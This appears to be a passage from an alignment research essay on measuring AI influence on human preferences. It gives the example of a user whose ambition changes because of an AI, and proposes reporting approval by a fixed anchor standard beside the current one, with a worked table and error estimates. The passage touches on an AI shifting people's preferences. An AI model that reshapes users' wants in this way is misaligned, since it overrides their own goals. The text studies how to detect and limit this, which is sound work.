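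An AI trained on an uninfluenceable signal can still influence people. Derek's case shows that an AI pursuing an independent standard can change someone, since without the AI he would have kept wanting to be a poet. A developer may therefore want a separate limit on influence, like those in *Constructive Alignment*. When researchers can't observe preferences directly, they could apply such a limit by measuring how far people's choices in a fixed situation differ from those they would have made under a baseline policy. That difference is as hard to estimate as induced drift.

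### Reporting a fixed score beside a current one

For evaluation, the developer doesn't have to choose a single standard. Suppose raters approve 72% of the chatbot's answers in both January and June, but approval of the anchor items falls from 80% to 72%. The log-odds adjustment puts June's answers at 80% by January's standard. A report could give both figures:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
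| Approval by the standard of the day | 72% | 72% |
| Approval by January's standard | 72% | 80% |

The fixed-standard score shows that the answers have improved, but the current score shows that people are no more satisfied. A developer might abandon changes that were working if they saw only the current score, or miss that users had come to need more if they saw only the fixed-standard score. For example, in Chen and colleagues' results, the models on Arena improved greatly, but the share of "both are bad" votes ended almost where it began.

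Adding approval ratings from a panel not exposed to the chatbot would help show how much of the gap between the two scores the chatbot caused, if the panel's ratings started at a similar level.

The fixed standard also needs occasional updates, because anchors go out of date and January's standard eventually matters little. The developer can have raters judge the old and new anchor sets in the same month, then use the overlap to connect the two series. Each connection adds some error. If each has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, ten of them give a combined standard error of about 4.7 points, so a comparison across many updates can detect only large changes.
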